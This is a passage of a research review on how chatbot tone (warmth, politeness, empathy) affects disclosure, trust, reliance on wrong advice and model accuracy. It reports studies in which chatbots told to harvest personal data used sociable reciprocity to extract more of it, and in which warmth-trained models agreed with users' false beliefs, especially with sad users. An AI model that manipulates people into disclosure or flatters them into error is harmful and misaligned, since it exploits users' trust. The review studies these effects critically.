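Ryan Raimi and colleagues showed nearly 2,000 people a short exchange of messages between a therapist and a client with depression, according to TechTarget's *Rewrites needed as patients say mental health chatbots are judgmental*. Some participants believed the therapist was human and others believed it was a chatbot. People found the chatbot more judgemental, even though the messages were identical. Those who did were less willing to use the service, disclose information to it or follow its recommendations.

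The researchers also interviewed 41 people to find out why. In Temple University's *study questions whether chatbots are more judgmental their human counterparts* (2025), co-author Ayabakan explains that people thought chatbots lacked empathy, compassion and the ability to validate their feelings, adding, "They cannot understand deeply because they don't have those human experiences."

This seems to contradict the other experiments, but the researchers may have measured different things. Fear of negative evaluation is the worry that somebody thinks less of you. The people Raimi and colleagues interviewed described something closer to a hasty verdict, reached without understanding the problem. An online form that asks five questions and returns "moderate depression" might not embarrass anyone, but many people would find its verdict crude. Similarly, people could stop worrying that a chatbot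 will think less of them and still feel that it judges them too quickly.

The studies also compared AI with different kinds of people. Raveendhran and Foulk used coworkers, a hotline worker and other participants, whereas Raimi and colleagues used a mental health professional, whose job includes listening without judging. People may feel safer with a chatbot than with a colleague, but less safe than with a good therapist. Raimi's participants also read about a hypothetical client instead of disclosing anything themselves, so they had no embarrassment of their own that a chatbot could relieve. Some coverage calls them "patients", which overstates how close the study came to real care. Asking the same people both sets of questions after a conversation about their own problems would show which explanation is right.

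Raimi argues that "It must be difficult to feel socially isolated" sounds insincere from a chatbot because software has never been isolated. He recommends removing lines such as "I know how you feel". Instead, a chatbot could admit that it has not had the user's experience and offer a solution based on what has helped others. TechTarget describes this idea as at an early stage. The experiments do not test it, because they changed only who supposedly wrote the messages.

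In the first of those lines, the chatbot also interprets the user's feelings, the kind of cognitive empathy that did relatively well in other experiments. People may accept this more easily from a chatbot that helps with a rash than from one that takes a therapist's place.

### The promise of privacy

Privacy can encourage honesty even when an interviewer is in the room. Gratch and colleagues describe a survey method in which the interviewer asks a question aloud and the respondent writes the answer on a sheet that goes into a sealed envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know somebody will eventually read the sheet. Not having to watch anyone react is apparently part of the reason.

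People might also worry about who will read their answers later. For example, American service members returning from deployment report symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) on an official form. Their answers go into their military health records, and they may fear losing a posting or a security clearance. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier study in which soldiers who answered anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms as the official results showed. These soldiers were volunteers, however, so they may have differed from the rest.

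A chatbot's wording alone can create an impression of privacy. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) compared two chatbots that asked the same questions. One called itself a "friendly stranger" that would not remember the conversation, which would help it "remain judgement free". The other called itself a "friendly companion" that would remember what people shared and get to know them better. Each participant talked to one of the chatbots on two days, once about loneliness and relationships and once about hobbies.

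People felt more comfortable disclosing to the stranger than to the companion when they talked about loneliness first. When they talked about hobbies first, comfort did not differ significantly, and people enjoyed the companion more and were keener to continue with it. Some participants found the companion intrusive unless it had started with easy topics. A chatbot that offers closeness before discussing something easy may therefore make a nervous user less comfortable, despite its warmer wording.

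The experiment did not test privacy on its own, because the stranger also promised not to judge, and the companion's screen showed the previous day's conversation, which reminded people that a record existed. Any of these could have affected how comfortable people felt.

### What kind wording adds

Few studies test the effect of kind wording on its own. Gratch, Raimi, and Raveendhran and Foulk (in their first two studies) kept the words the same and changed who people thought was speaking. The mood diary experiment by Bowman and colleagues varied the chatbot's wording instead, and people felt more able to express themselves with the friendly version. But the participants were acting out mildly pleasant situations, so they had nothing shameful to hide.

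Lucas and colleagues came closer to testing whether kindness helps people disclose something they do hide. They asked soldiers about three core symptoms of PTSD, first on an anonymous form and then in an interview with a sympathetic virtual human. The interview was also anonymous, so the promise of privacy should not explain the difference in answers. In the first study, they also obtained the soldiers' answers on the official form. The table gives the average number of symptoms people reported.

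| Format | Study 1 (24 people) | Study 2 (126 people) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Official form | 0.25 | – |
| Anonymous form | 0.33 | 1.05 |
| Virtual interviewer | 0.79 | 1.21 |

In the first study, soldiers reported significantly more symptoms to the interviewer than on either form, and anonymity alone made no significant difference. But the interviewer asked more open questions than the forms did, which could have drawn out more symptoms. The second study, of serving soldiers and veterans, used the same wording for both formats. The difference shrank to 0.16 symptoms and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08).

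That smaller difference came almost entirely from people with milder symptoms on a separate PTSD questionnaire. On average, they reported 0.17 symptoms on the anonymous form and 0.53 to the virtual interviewer. People with more severe symptoms reported about the same number both ways. Lucas and colleagues suggest that a virtual interviewer could detect people whom standard forms miss. Chance may explain part of the pattern, because people selected for low scores on one questionnaire tend to score somewhat higher on the next measure.

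These studies can't show that kind words led people to report more symptoms in the interview. The interviewer spoke, nodded and asked people to elaborate, whereas the form only allowed "yes" or "no" answers. Everyone also completed the anonymous form before the interview, so they had time to think about the questions. The researchers did not check the answers against a clinician's diagnosis, so it is uncertain whether the additional reports were more accurate. A stronger test would use two virtual interviewers with the same questions and gestures, and remove the sympathetic sentences from one.

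Cox and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that a more formal style can encourage people to reveal health information. People may find it easier to describe a symptom to a chatbot that sounds clinical than to one that sounds friendly, much like the caregivers who wanted medical answers to sound clinical.

Real patients have also objected to friendly wording. In *Patient perceptions of rapport in a health appointment booking chatbot*, Dippold, Ghosh and Mold (2026) studied Asa, a chatbot that invites patients to cervical screening and books their appointments. They interviewed seven patients at the surgery trying it out and surveyed 300 people eligible for screening.

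The University of Surrey's *Pushy NHS chatbots risk putting patients off screening appointments, researchers warn* (2026) reports that patients who liked the chatbot Asa called it "friendly", "kind" and "not forceful". Others found the phrase "Let's book you in" aggressive, and many found follow-up messages within 24 hours intrusive. People with mental health difficulties or demanding caring responsibilities felt it was unfair to press them for a quick answer.

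The chemistry tutor that McLaren and colleagues tested used "Let's" to make instructions more polite. Students who open a chemistry problem have already agreed to work on it, but a patient who receives an unexpected WhatsApp message about a screening appointment may read "Let's book you in" as treating an open decision as settled. In Brown and Levinson's terms, the phrase appeals to positive face but threatens negative face, the wish to act without interference. A question such as "Would you like to see some times?" would leave the decision with the patient.

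Several patients found Asa easier to talk to than a person. If they had to cancel an appointment because of menstruation, they said they would rather tell a chatbot with a woman's name than a male receptionist. Either the chatbot's persona or the absence of a man could explain this preference, even if its tone had no effect. The study shows which phrases people noticed and disliked, but it had no comparison version of Asa, so it can't show how much those phrases affected bookings or disclosure.

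### Feeling safe without being safe

Users can feel safe for reasons unrelated to the actual risk. In the experiment by Gratch and colleagues, some people who believed they were talking to a computer had a hidden human operator. Their fear depended on what they believed, even when that belief was false. Cox and colleagues recorded what people wrote to the "stranger" that promised to forget, in order to fix technical problems and count words, but did not inspect the content. A less scrupulous company could make the same promise and read everything.

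Some users expect confidentiality. Bowman and colleagues describe workshops and interviews in which teenagers thought they could trust a chatbot with their secrets more than they could trust their friends. A teenager worried about gossip may not consider that the chatbot's operator could store the conversation for years.

Empathetic wording may make people less careful. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and some had told it about grief or trauma. Most took no steps to protect their privacy during these conversations. One grieving participant felt understood partly because the chatbot recalled earlier conversations, which required a system to store them. A few participants typed instead of speaking to protect their privacy, because they thought a voice conversation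 could more easily absorb them and lead them to reveal too much.

These are people's own accounts, so they don't prove that empathy caused the extra disclosure. People may turn to an empathetic chatbot because they already want to talk. But some participants became suspicious of the chatbot's intentions when empathy seemed to replace practical help. One who felt manipulated said, "It comes across as skipping over the issue."

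*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports an experiment comparing how much people disclosed to a harmless chatbot and to malicious ones instructed to collect details such as names, ages and jobs. Some of the malicious chatbots asked openly. They appeared to collect the most, but people trusted them less, considered them much riskier and probably gave some false or incomplete answers. Another used reciprocity, a more sociable give-and-take. People disclosed significantly more to it than to the harmless chatbot, yet considered it less risky than the ones that asked openly.

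The instructions probably changed what each chatbot asked as well as its tone, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of courtesy. It does show that a sociable chatbot can extract personal information without causing the alarm that would normally make people careful. The suspicion that a blunt request provokes can therefore be useful to users. Many of Asa's users became suspicious when it invited them to "chat to me as if I am a real person", although the line was presumably meant to put them at ease.

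We have to weigh these risks against the harm of telling nobody. Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues note in *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* that many people who could benefit from psychotherapy go without it, some because of shame, stigma or fear of judgement, and others because of cost or waiting lists. Someone who would never tell a doctor about suicidal thoughts may first mention them to a chatbot, even one that isn't fully private. But they might then feel less need to tell anyone who could intervene, or come to depend on the chatbot emotionally.

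Whether disclosure helps someone depends largely on what happens to the information afterward. Lucas and colleagues assured the soldiers that nobody outside the research team would see the recordings. If an army used the same gentle interviewer for official screening, a soldier who admitted to nightmares might get treatment sooner, but the admission could also end up in the soldier's health record, which is why soldiers were reluctant to report symptoms to begin with.

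## Whether warm wording makes people accept wrong advice

Someone who feels comfortable telling a chatbot about a problem still has to decide whether to follow its advice. To test whether a pleasant tone makes that decision worse, researchers need to use a chatbot that sometimes gives wrong advice and count how often people follow the wrong advice. Few of the experiments described so far did this.

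### Courteous automation that makes mistakes

*Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* (Parasuraman and Miller, 2004) was an early test of manners in an unreliable machine, though not a chatbot. Sixteen people, some of them pilots, used a flight simulator. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated assistant monitored the engines. When it detected a possible fault, it displayed a message about which readings to check. Its advice was right for 8 out of 10 faults in one condition and 6 out of 10 in the other.

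The assistant was also either polite or rude. The polite version gave five seconds' warning before a message, kept quiet if the person was already making the check, and waited for them to finish before suggesting another. The rude version interrupted without warning and rushed people. One participant said, "I hated it when it kept interrupting me."

People diagnosed more faults correctly when the assistant was more reliable, and also when it was more polite. They did almost as well with the polite but unreliable assistant as with the rude but reliable one. Their trust ratings followed the same pattern. This is a calibration problem, because people should trust a system that is right 60% of the time less than one that is right 80% of the time.

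However, people in the experiment made better diagnoses with the polite assistant, perhaps because it let them concentrate, so the experiment does not show that politeness led them into mistakes. To check whether interruptions alone explained the result, Parasuraman and Miller gave four more people general reminders. It made no significant difference whether the reminders interrupted them, but four people are too few to settle the question. Parasuraman and Miller call their results preliminary. "Etiquette" in this experiment also meant the timing of messages, not their wording, so it is weak evidence about the effect of courteous wording.

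Guyton and colleagues later found that people relied more on automation with bad etiquette, according to catlab's *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), a post on a Clemson University blog. This helped them when the automation was most capable, but it also increased their workload and made them less confident in themselves. People who doubt their own ability may rely on a machine even if they find it rude.

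### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin tested the effect of a chatbot's politeness in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In the study, 196 students at a university and a military academy took a difficult quiz of 30 questions, each with four possible answers. Of these students, 76 had no help, 68 had a neutral chatbot and 52 had a polite one. Both chatbots gave convincing wrong answers to nine of the questions. For example, when asked who designed Hearst Castle in California, they might name an invented Italian immigrant instead of the real architect, Julia Morgan.

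Pak and colleagues analysed the results with signal detection theory, which separates two reasons why someone might accept fewer wrong answers. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell right answers from wrong ones. Response bias is how readily they accept answers in general. An airport screener who changes their bias by searching more bags will find more knives, but will also search more harmless bags. A screener who learns to recognise knives on the X-ray has become more sensitive. In the earlier example of three users, the credulous user accepted 95% of both right and wrong advice, and so had no sensitivity.

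| Measure | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accepted a right answer | 64% | 62% |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 25% | 20% |
| Sensitivity (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Response bias (higher is more cautious) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Quiz score | 68% | 69% |
| Trust in the chatbot (out of 10) | 6.03 | 5.69 |
| Mental demand of the task | 3.75 | 4.71 |

Students who had the polite chatbot accepted fewer wrong answers, were slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and were more cautious. The difference in trust was not statistically significant, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the effect.

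The effect of politeness may be larger than the table suggests. Pak and colleagues describe the first two rows as the percentages of right and of wrong answers that students accepted, but this does not fit the quiz scores. A group that accepted 62% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones could have scored at most 67%, and the polite group averaged 69%. The figures do fit if they are percentages of all 30 questions. In that case, students accepted 91% of the neutral chatbot's right answers and 83% of its wrong ones, compared with 89% and 67% for the polite chatbot. Politeness would then have stopped students from accepting about one in five of the wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted, while barely reducing how many right answers they accepted. Most students would still have accepted most of the wrong answers. The sensitivity and bias scores were apparently calculated from the same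 percentages, so their exact values are doubtful.

It is less clear that courtesy itself made students careful. They found the task more mentally demanding with the polite chatbot, which suggests that they read its answers more closely, perhaps because the wording was odd. The researchers had a language model add two polite phrases to each neutral answer. In the published example, which begins "With respect, Julia Morgan", they also told it to make the text less conversational. The polite version of the wrong answer ends by saying that the invented architect's contribution "warrants polite further inquiry", which may have made students suspicious. These answers were formal and a little stilted, while many chatbots sound cheerful.

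### A cheerful chatbot that is wrong half the time

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested a tone much closer to a friendly commercial chatbot's. They gave 199 people six factual questions with four options each, and showed them an answer to each from either a neutral or a warm chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Three of the six answers were wrong. For example, one question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, and the chatbot gave the *Anopheles* mosquito instead of the Champawat tigress.

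The researchers made each warm answer by rewriting the neutral one with the same facts. The warm version opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and closed with an offer to explore the topic further. People rated it warmer than the neutral one (5.66 versus 4.78 out of 7). They could ask the chatbot more questions, click a button for a web search, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

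People who had the warm chatbot were more likely to choose its answer when that answer was wrong. Yazan and colleagues report the difference as 0.72 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.33 and a p-value of 0.030. This is easier to interpret as an odds ratio:

- The odds ratio is e^0.72, or about 2.05, so warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer.
- The 95% confidence interval in log-odds is 0.72 ± 1.96 × 0.33, or 0.07 to 1.37. As an odds ratio, that is 1.08 to 3.92.

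Doubling the odds raises the probability by a smaller factor. The statistical model implies that a typical participant would have about a 35% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot's wrong answer to a typical question, and about a 53% chance with the warm one. If the 35% is right, the confidence interval for the warm chatbot runs from 37% to 68%, so warmth might have hardly any effect or a very large one.

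The model adjusts for people's trust in chatbots and for how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot, but people rated both after seeing the chatbot's answers. If warmth changed those ratings, adjusting for them could make the effect of warmth look larger or smaller than it was.

### More agreement with wrong answers, or with all answers?

The result for wrong answers sounds alarming on its own. It looks different next to the result for right answers.

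| Chatbot's answer | Log-odds (standard error) | Odds ratio (95% interval) | p-value | Typical agreement, neutral to warm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong | 0.72 (0.33) | 2.05 (1.08–3.92) | 0.030 | 35% to 53% |
| Right | 0.66 (0.35) | 1.93 (0.97–3.84) | 0.057 | 75% to 85% |
| All answers together | 0.47 (0.27) | 1.60 (0.94–2.72) | 0.077 | – |

Yazan and colleagues emphasise wrong answers because only that result was statistically significant. They suggest that wrong answers often conflict with what people find elsewhere, and that warmth then makes people more likely to side with the chatbot. This is possible, but warmth had almost the same effect on agreement with right and wrong answers. One p-value was just below the conventional 0.05 threshold and the other just above it, which is no evidence that the effects differ. A simpler explanation is that people agreed more with the warm chatbot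 whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, warmth would have changed their response bias but not their ability to spot errors.

A general rise in agreement can still be harmful, depending on how often the chatbot is wrong. If warmth raises agreement by the amounts in the last column, people given 50 right and 50 wrong answers will accept about 5 more right answers and 9 more wrong ones. With 90 right and 10 wrong answers, they will accept about 9 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones. Accepting 2 more wrong answers in order to gain 9 right ones looks worthwhile for trivia but may not be for drug doses.

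The experiment did not find that warmth made people less accurate. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds ratio for choosing the right answer was about 0.75 with the warm version, but the interval (0.42 to 1.35) includes 1, which would mean no difference. Agreement with the chatbot could rise without a matching fall in accuracy partly because each question had two other wrong options. Someone the warm chatbot persuaded to choose the mosquito might otherwise have chosen another wrong animal.

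Warmth also had no significant effect on whether people checked the answers. Most people seemed to have a fixed habit, with 82 visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. One participant said, "I kind of blindly trust it." People who knew more about terms such as "hallucination" did not check more often, but they chose the right answer more often when the chatbot was wrong.

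When asked how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven of the 199 people mentioned its warmth. Four of them counted it against the chatbot, including one who noted that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth influenced people without their noticing. That may be so, but people often leave things out of short written answers, and the experiment did not ask them directly whether the tone had affected them.

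The participants may also have differed from the average user. Most people who started the survey left after learning they had to install a browser extension, so those who stayed were probably more comfortable with technology or less worried about privacy.

### An assistant that argues with experts

The same research group then found no sign that warmth makes people follow a chatbot's advice. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in the UK read about an invented city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts had listed the risks and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and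 answered both questions again.

The assistant gave everyone the same counterarguments, but its tone was either neutral or warm, with emojis and praise such as "Great question". Some participants got a standard explanation, while others got one with comparisons from their own job, studies or hobbies. The table shows how much people's confidence in the experts fell, and how many of those who first approved the budget later rejected it.

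| Assistant | Fall in confidence (points) | Switched from approving to rejecting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neutral, standard | 11.5 | 60% (41 of 68) |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 | 54% (39 of 72) |
| Warm, standard | 4.0 | 58% (42 of 73) |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 | 56% (44 of 78) |

The assistant that used neutral wording and a standard explanation was the most persuasive, though its lead over the warm assistant with a tailored explanation was not statistically significant. Among people who received the standard explanation, the warm assistant lowered their confidence by about 8 points less than the neutral one, after adjustment for differences between participants. Warmth did not reduce persuasiveness in this way when the explanation was tailored.

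Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and emojis may have shown people that the assistant was trying to persuade them, or made it seem less competent, but they did not test either explanation. For example, a person who asks an obvious question about a flood barrier and is told it is a great question might suspect that the praise is meant to persuade them.

Warmth made no detectable difference to decisions. When the tailored and standard versions are combined, 57% of people switched to rejecting the budget whether the assistant was warm or neutral. Given the sample size, the true difference could still be about 11 percentage points in either direction. The increase in the search experiment was about 18 points for a typical person, so the results conflict somewhat, unless the difference between the tasks explains it.

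It might for several reasons. The search experiment had right answers and paid people a little for finding them, whereas the flood decision had no consequences for participants. People in the search experiment also often had to choose between the chatbot and a website that disagreed with it. People in the flood experiment heard an expert opinion and then an argument against it, with no way to check either. The small influence of a friendly tone may matter more when someone is hesitating between two specific answers.

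The flood experiment can't measure over-reliance, because neither the experts nor the assistant was right. It also had no group that reconsidered without talking to an assistant, so some people might have changed their minds anyway. Still, the results suggest that a chatbot can turn people against expert advice without sounding friendly. Of those who had agreed with the experts, 57% switched to the assistant's side, while only 9.5% of those who had disagreed with the experts moved towards them.

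### Friendly answers and the habit of checking

People are less likely to accept wrong advice if they look at the sources behind it. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, examined whether a chatbot's style affects whether people do this in a health search. They gave 57 people a prepared conversation about coffee and heart health. Each of the chatbot's three replies linked to two accurate sources, but one reply contained a factual error. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions, with a small bonus for each correct answer.

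The design was split evenly between a friendly persona and a scientific one. The friendly persona used emojis, humour and informal phrases, and said that filtered coffee was less likely to "mess up your cholesterol levels" than boiled coffee. The scientific persona called filtered coffee "less atherogenic", meaning less likely to clog the arteries. The researchers expected people to find the scientific persona more credible, and so to check it less and make more mistakes.

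The experiment found no significant difference between the personas in how often people agreed with the chatbot, how accurate their answers were or how much they trusted it. This is weak evidence that style doesn't matter, because each person saw only one error, which gave just 57 chances to accept a wrong statement. Agreement was also a poor guide to what people had understood, since some drew the wrong conclusion from a correct reply and others reached the right answer from a wrong reply.

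People who had the friendly persona opened the source pages more often, according to the statistical analysis. But 38 of the 57 people clicked no links, while four opened source pages more than 20 times. The method that Degachi and colleagues used is designed for counts that vary much less than this, so a few people who checked often could have produced the result.

The effect also seemed to depend on health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information. People with high health literacy checked more with the friendly persona, as the researchers had predicted, but people with low health literacy clicked on more links with the scientific one. Degachi and colleagues suggest that people with low health literacy found the scientific persona's language hard to follow and looked for an explanation. If so, making medical answers easier to read could make some people less likely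 to check them. But only 17 people had low health literacy, and they were divided between the two personas, so this pattern may not hold in a larger study.

Some people trusted the chatbot because it provided links, even though they had not opened them. One said they were satisfied "since it also pasted source links". Others did not want to leave the conversation because they used chatbots to have all the information in one place. Links, like a friendly tone, can therefore reassure people without leading them to verify anything.

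### Whether people mistake warmth for competence

Warm wording could increase agreement by making a chatbot seem more capable than it is, but the evidence for this is weak.

For *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, mostly students, hold short conversations with a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships. They varied the chatbot's warmth and competence separately by instructing it to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of each. In a second group, they varied cognitive and affective empathy in the same way. Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two exchanges.

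| Raised from minimal to maximal | Change in trust | Change in perceived usefulness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Competence | +2.31 | +3.02 |
| Warmth | +0.60 | +0.53 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.87 |
| Affective empathy | no significant effect | no significant effect |

Competence increased trust almost four times as much as warmth did. Nearly all of the gain from warmth came between the minimal and medium levels, so making an already friendly chatbot effusive may not increase trust further. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human but did not make people trust it more. This fits the healthcare experiments in which claiming to share a user's feelings led to less acceptance than showing an understanding of them.

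People also found the warmer chatbot slightly more useful. Kadambi and colleagues did not keep the content of the answers identical, so the chatbot's friendliness may have improved people's opinion of its help, or the instruction to be warm may have led it to write better answers.

The experiment gives two reasons to be cautious about assuming that people's trust is calibrated. First, the effect of warmth did not detectably depend on competence, and people trusted the warm chatbot slightly more even when it had been instructed to be incompetent. Similarly, people in the search experiment agreed more with the warm chatbot whether it was right or wrong. Second, people were responding to how competent the chatbot appeared. Incompetence was probably easy to notice at the minimal level, but a fluent wrong answer can sound as competent as a right one, so valuing competence above warmth protects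 users only if they can recognise competence.

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) compared AI advisers with different personalities. In one comparison, people felt more emotional trust in an extroverted adviser than in a conscientious one (5.24 against 4.71, p = 0.034). In another, the difference was small and not significant (5.15 against 5.04). Trust in the advisers' competence hardly differed in either comparison. People may have felt more comfortable with the extroverted adviser, but they did not seem to think it knew more.

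They were also poor judges of the advice itself. An adviser with accurate information about the user's preferences helped people make better decisions than one without it, yet people trusted both about equally. According to *The Decision to Verify*, the extroverted adviser also gave objectively worse guidance than the conscientious one. These results are a reason for concern, but they don't prove that warm wording makes people accept bad advice, because an extroverted style is not quite the same as a warm one and the result for emotional trust appeared in only one comparison.

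Other results also suggest that people judge courtesy and competence separately. Polite feedback did not affect ratings of a tutor's expertise in the study by Brummernhenrich and colleagues, and students in the quiz by Pak and colleagues rated the neutral and polite chatbots about equally for expertise and quality. If warmth does make people accept more answers, it may do so without making the chatbot seem more competent. Yazan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people saw warmer chatbots as less risky, and someone who senses little risk might not bother to doubt an answer. People may also find it harder to disagree with a speaker who has just been nice to them, though none of these experiments tested that.

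### How far the results apply to health and education

Only the coffee experiment involved a health question with a wrong answer, and it was too small to show much about over-reliance. The quiz used college-level questions, but students were trying to score points rather than learn a subject, so accepting a right answer without working through it counted as a success. The remaining tests of reliance come from other areas and vary in how closely they resemble a patient's or student's situation.

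The search experiment probably applies best to quick factual questions, where the user sees a confident answer and decides whether to look further. Examples are a student looking up a date or a parent checking whether two medicines are safe together. But the researchers picked questions on which sources conflict, after finding that current models could answer most of the questions older models couldn't. They also made the chatbot wrong half the time. With a more accurate chatbot, the same increase in agreement would produce fewer mistakes, though users might also have less practice at noticing them.

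The flood experiment resembles a case in which a doctor recommends a treatment and a chatbot then argues that the doctor is being too cautious. A real patient might be much harder to persuade than someone reading about an invented city, because the patient's own health is at stake and they may have a long relationship with the doctor. But a patient who dislikes the treatment may want the chatbot to be right.

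Financial advice resembles medical advice in an important way, because most people can't judge the quality of either when they receive it. The flight simulator is less comparable. Its assistant decided when to interrupt, which makes it more like a hospital monitor than a chatbot that offers sympathy, and its users had to act within seconds.

The closest result from healthcare is that community health workers over-relied on a chatbot styled as a friend more than on a neutral one. This agrees with the search experiment, but a friend persona changes more than politeness. There is less evidence on mental wellness. None of the experiments in this section studied people in distress, who might depend more on a kind chatbot or have less energy to question it. Researchers would also struggle to measure over-reliance there, because questions such as whether to confront a relative rarely have a single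 right answer.

The experiments also control how often the chatbot is wrong, so tone can affect only how people respond to its errors. But when a company trains a model to be warm, the model's answers may change too, and some models become less accurate.

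## Whether warmer models are less accurate and agree too readily

Companies usually make a chatbot warmer by instructing or training the underlying model, which may change the content of its answers as well as their tone. If warm models make more mistakes, the harm to users could be compounded, because users may also be more likely to accept a wrong answer from a warm chatbot.

### Training five models to sound warmer

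Ibrahim and colleagues started with about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated to a public collection. They filtered out unsuitable material, sorted the rest by type of request (such as factual questions, advice and creative writing) and sampled each type equally, which left 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies. They then told GPT-4o to rewrite every reply in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts the same, and checked 50 of the rewrites.

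Next, they fine-tuned five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) on the rewritten conversations, training each one further to imitate the new replies. After two passes through the conversations, all five scored much higher on an automatic measure of warmth, which estimates whether a text is more likely to follow words like "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

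Each original model and its warm version then answered the same four sets of questions. Three sets had 500 questions each, and the disinformation set had 125. The researchers rephrased the medical exam questions to sound like a user asking about a relative. GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample of its marking.

| Question set | Increase in wrong answers (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
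| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinformation and conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

After adjusting for differences between models and question sets, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated an average increase in error rate of 7.43 percentage points, or about seven more wrong answers per 100 questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so the practical importance of the increase varies. Five more errors per 100 questions would more than double an error rate of 4% but raise a rate of 35% by a seventh.

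### Sad users and mistaken users

In some versions of the questions, the researchers also added a sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the chatbot or how much was at stake. In other versions, the user suggested a wrong answer. In one example that combines a feeling with a false belief, the user says they feel down, asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model replies that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm one sympathises and agrees that it is flat.

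| What the user's message contained | Increase in wrong answers (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| Admiration for or deference to the chatbot | 5.24 |
| Any of three emotions | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Most of the effect of emotion came from sadness, since the results for anger and happiness did not differ significantly from those for the question alone. This is worrying for mental wellness chatbots, whose users are often sad.

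Sycophancy accounts for only about four points of the 11-point increase in errors when users expressed false beliefs, because the warm models already made about seven more errors per 100 questions than the original models when users expressed no belief. The original models also made more errors when the user suggested a wrong answer, so warmth seems to have strengthened an existing tendency to agree.

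The abstract gives a much larger increase in warm models' error rates, of 10 to 30 points. Ibrahim and colleagues do not explain this range, and the averages they report run from 4.9 to 12.1 points. The range probably describes individual models under particular conditions, where the increase could be far above average. The figure of 7.43 is a better guide to how the training typically affected answers to ordinary questions.

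### What the controls rule out

Warm training could have increased errors for reasons unrelated to warmth. The researchers ran several further tests to check.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The training damaged the models' general abilities. | Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics | Scores barely changed, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on knowledge. |
| The training weakened the models' safeguards. | Harmful requests | Warm and original models refused at similar rates. |
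| Warm replies were shorter (734 characters on average, against 877). | Statistical adjustment for length | The increase in errors fell only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. |
| Any fine-tuning on these conversations causes errors. | Fine-tuning three models on "cold" versions of the replies | Results ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. |

The first result suggests that the larger models had not simply lost factual knowledge. A model might still pick the right option in a multiple-choice test but give a softer, less accurate answer to someone who seems upset.

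The cold versions are the most important control because they came from the same conversations. However, the cold replies were direct and concise as well as unemotional, and directness alone might improve accuracy. The researchers also did not run this test on Llama-8b, the model whose general knowledge had suffered. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), compared cold and warm training in only two models and found that the cold models made significantly fewer errors in around 90% of conditions. The figure was 79% after the researchers added GPT-4o, so the difference may have been less consistent in that model.

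Ibrahim and colleagues also instructed three of the original models to be warm, without further training. Accuracy fell again, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. The largest were 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, both when the user stated a false belief.

### Whether ordinary fine-tuning explains the errors

A more direct control is to fine-tune a model on the same kind of conversations without rewriting the replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and made three versions of it. One kept the original replies, one made them all warm, and one varied the tone with the subject. They then trained three small models, each with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a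 model), on each version.

The table averages their results over the three models. The first four rows show changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Test | Original replies | All warm | Tone varied by subject |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trivia | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| Medical questions | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |
| Mathematics problems | −13.3 | −8.0 | −6.0 |
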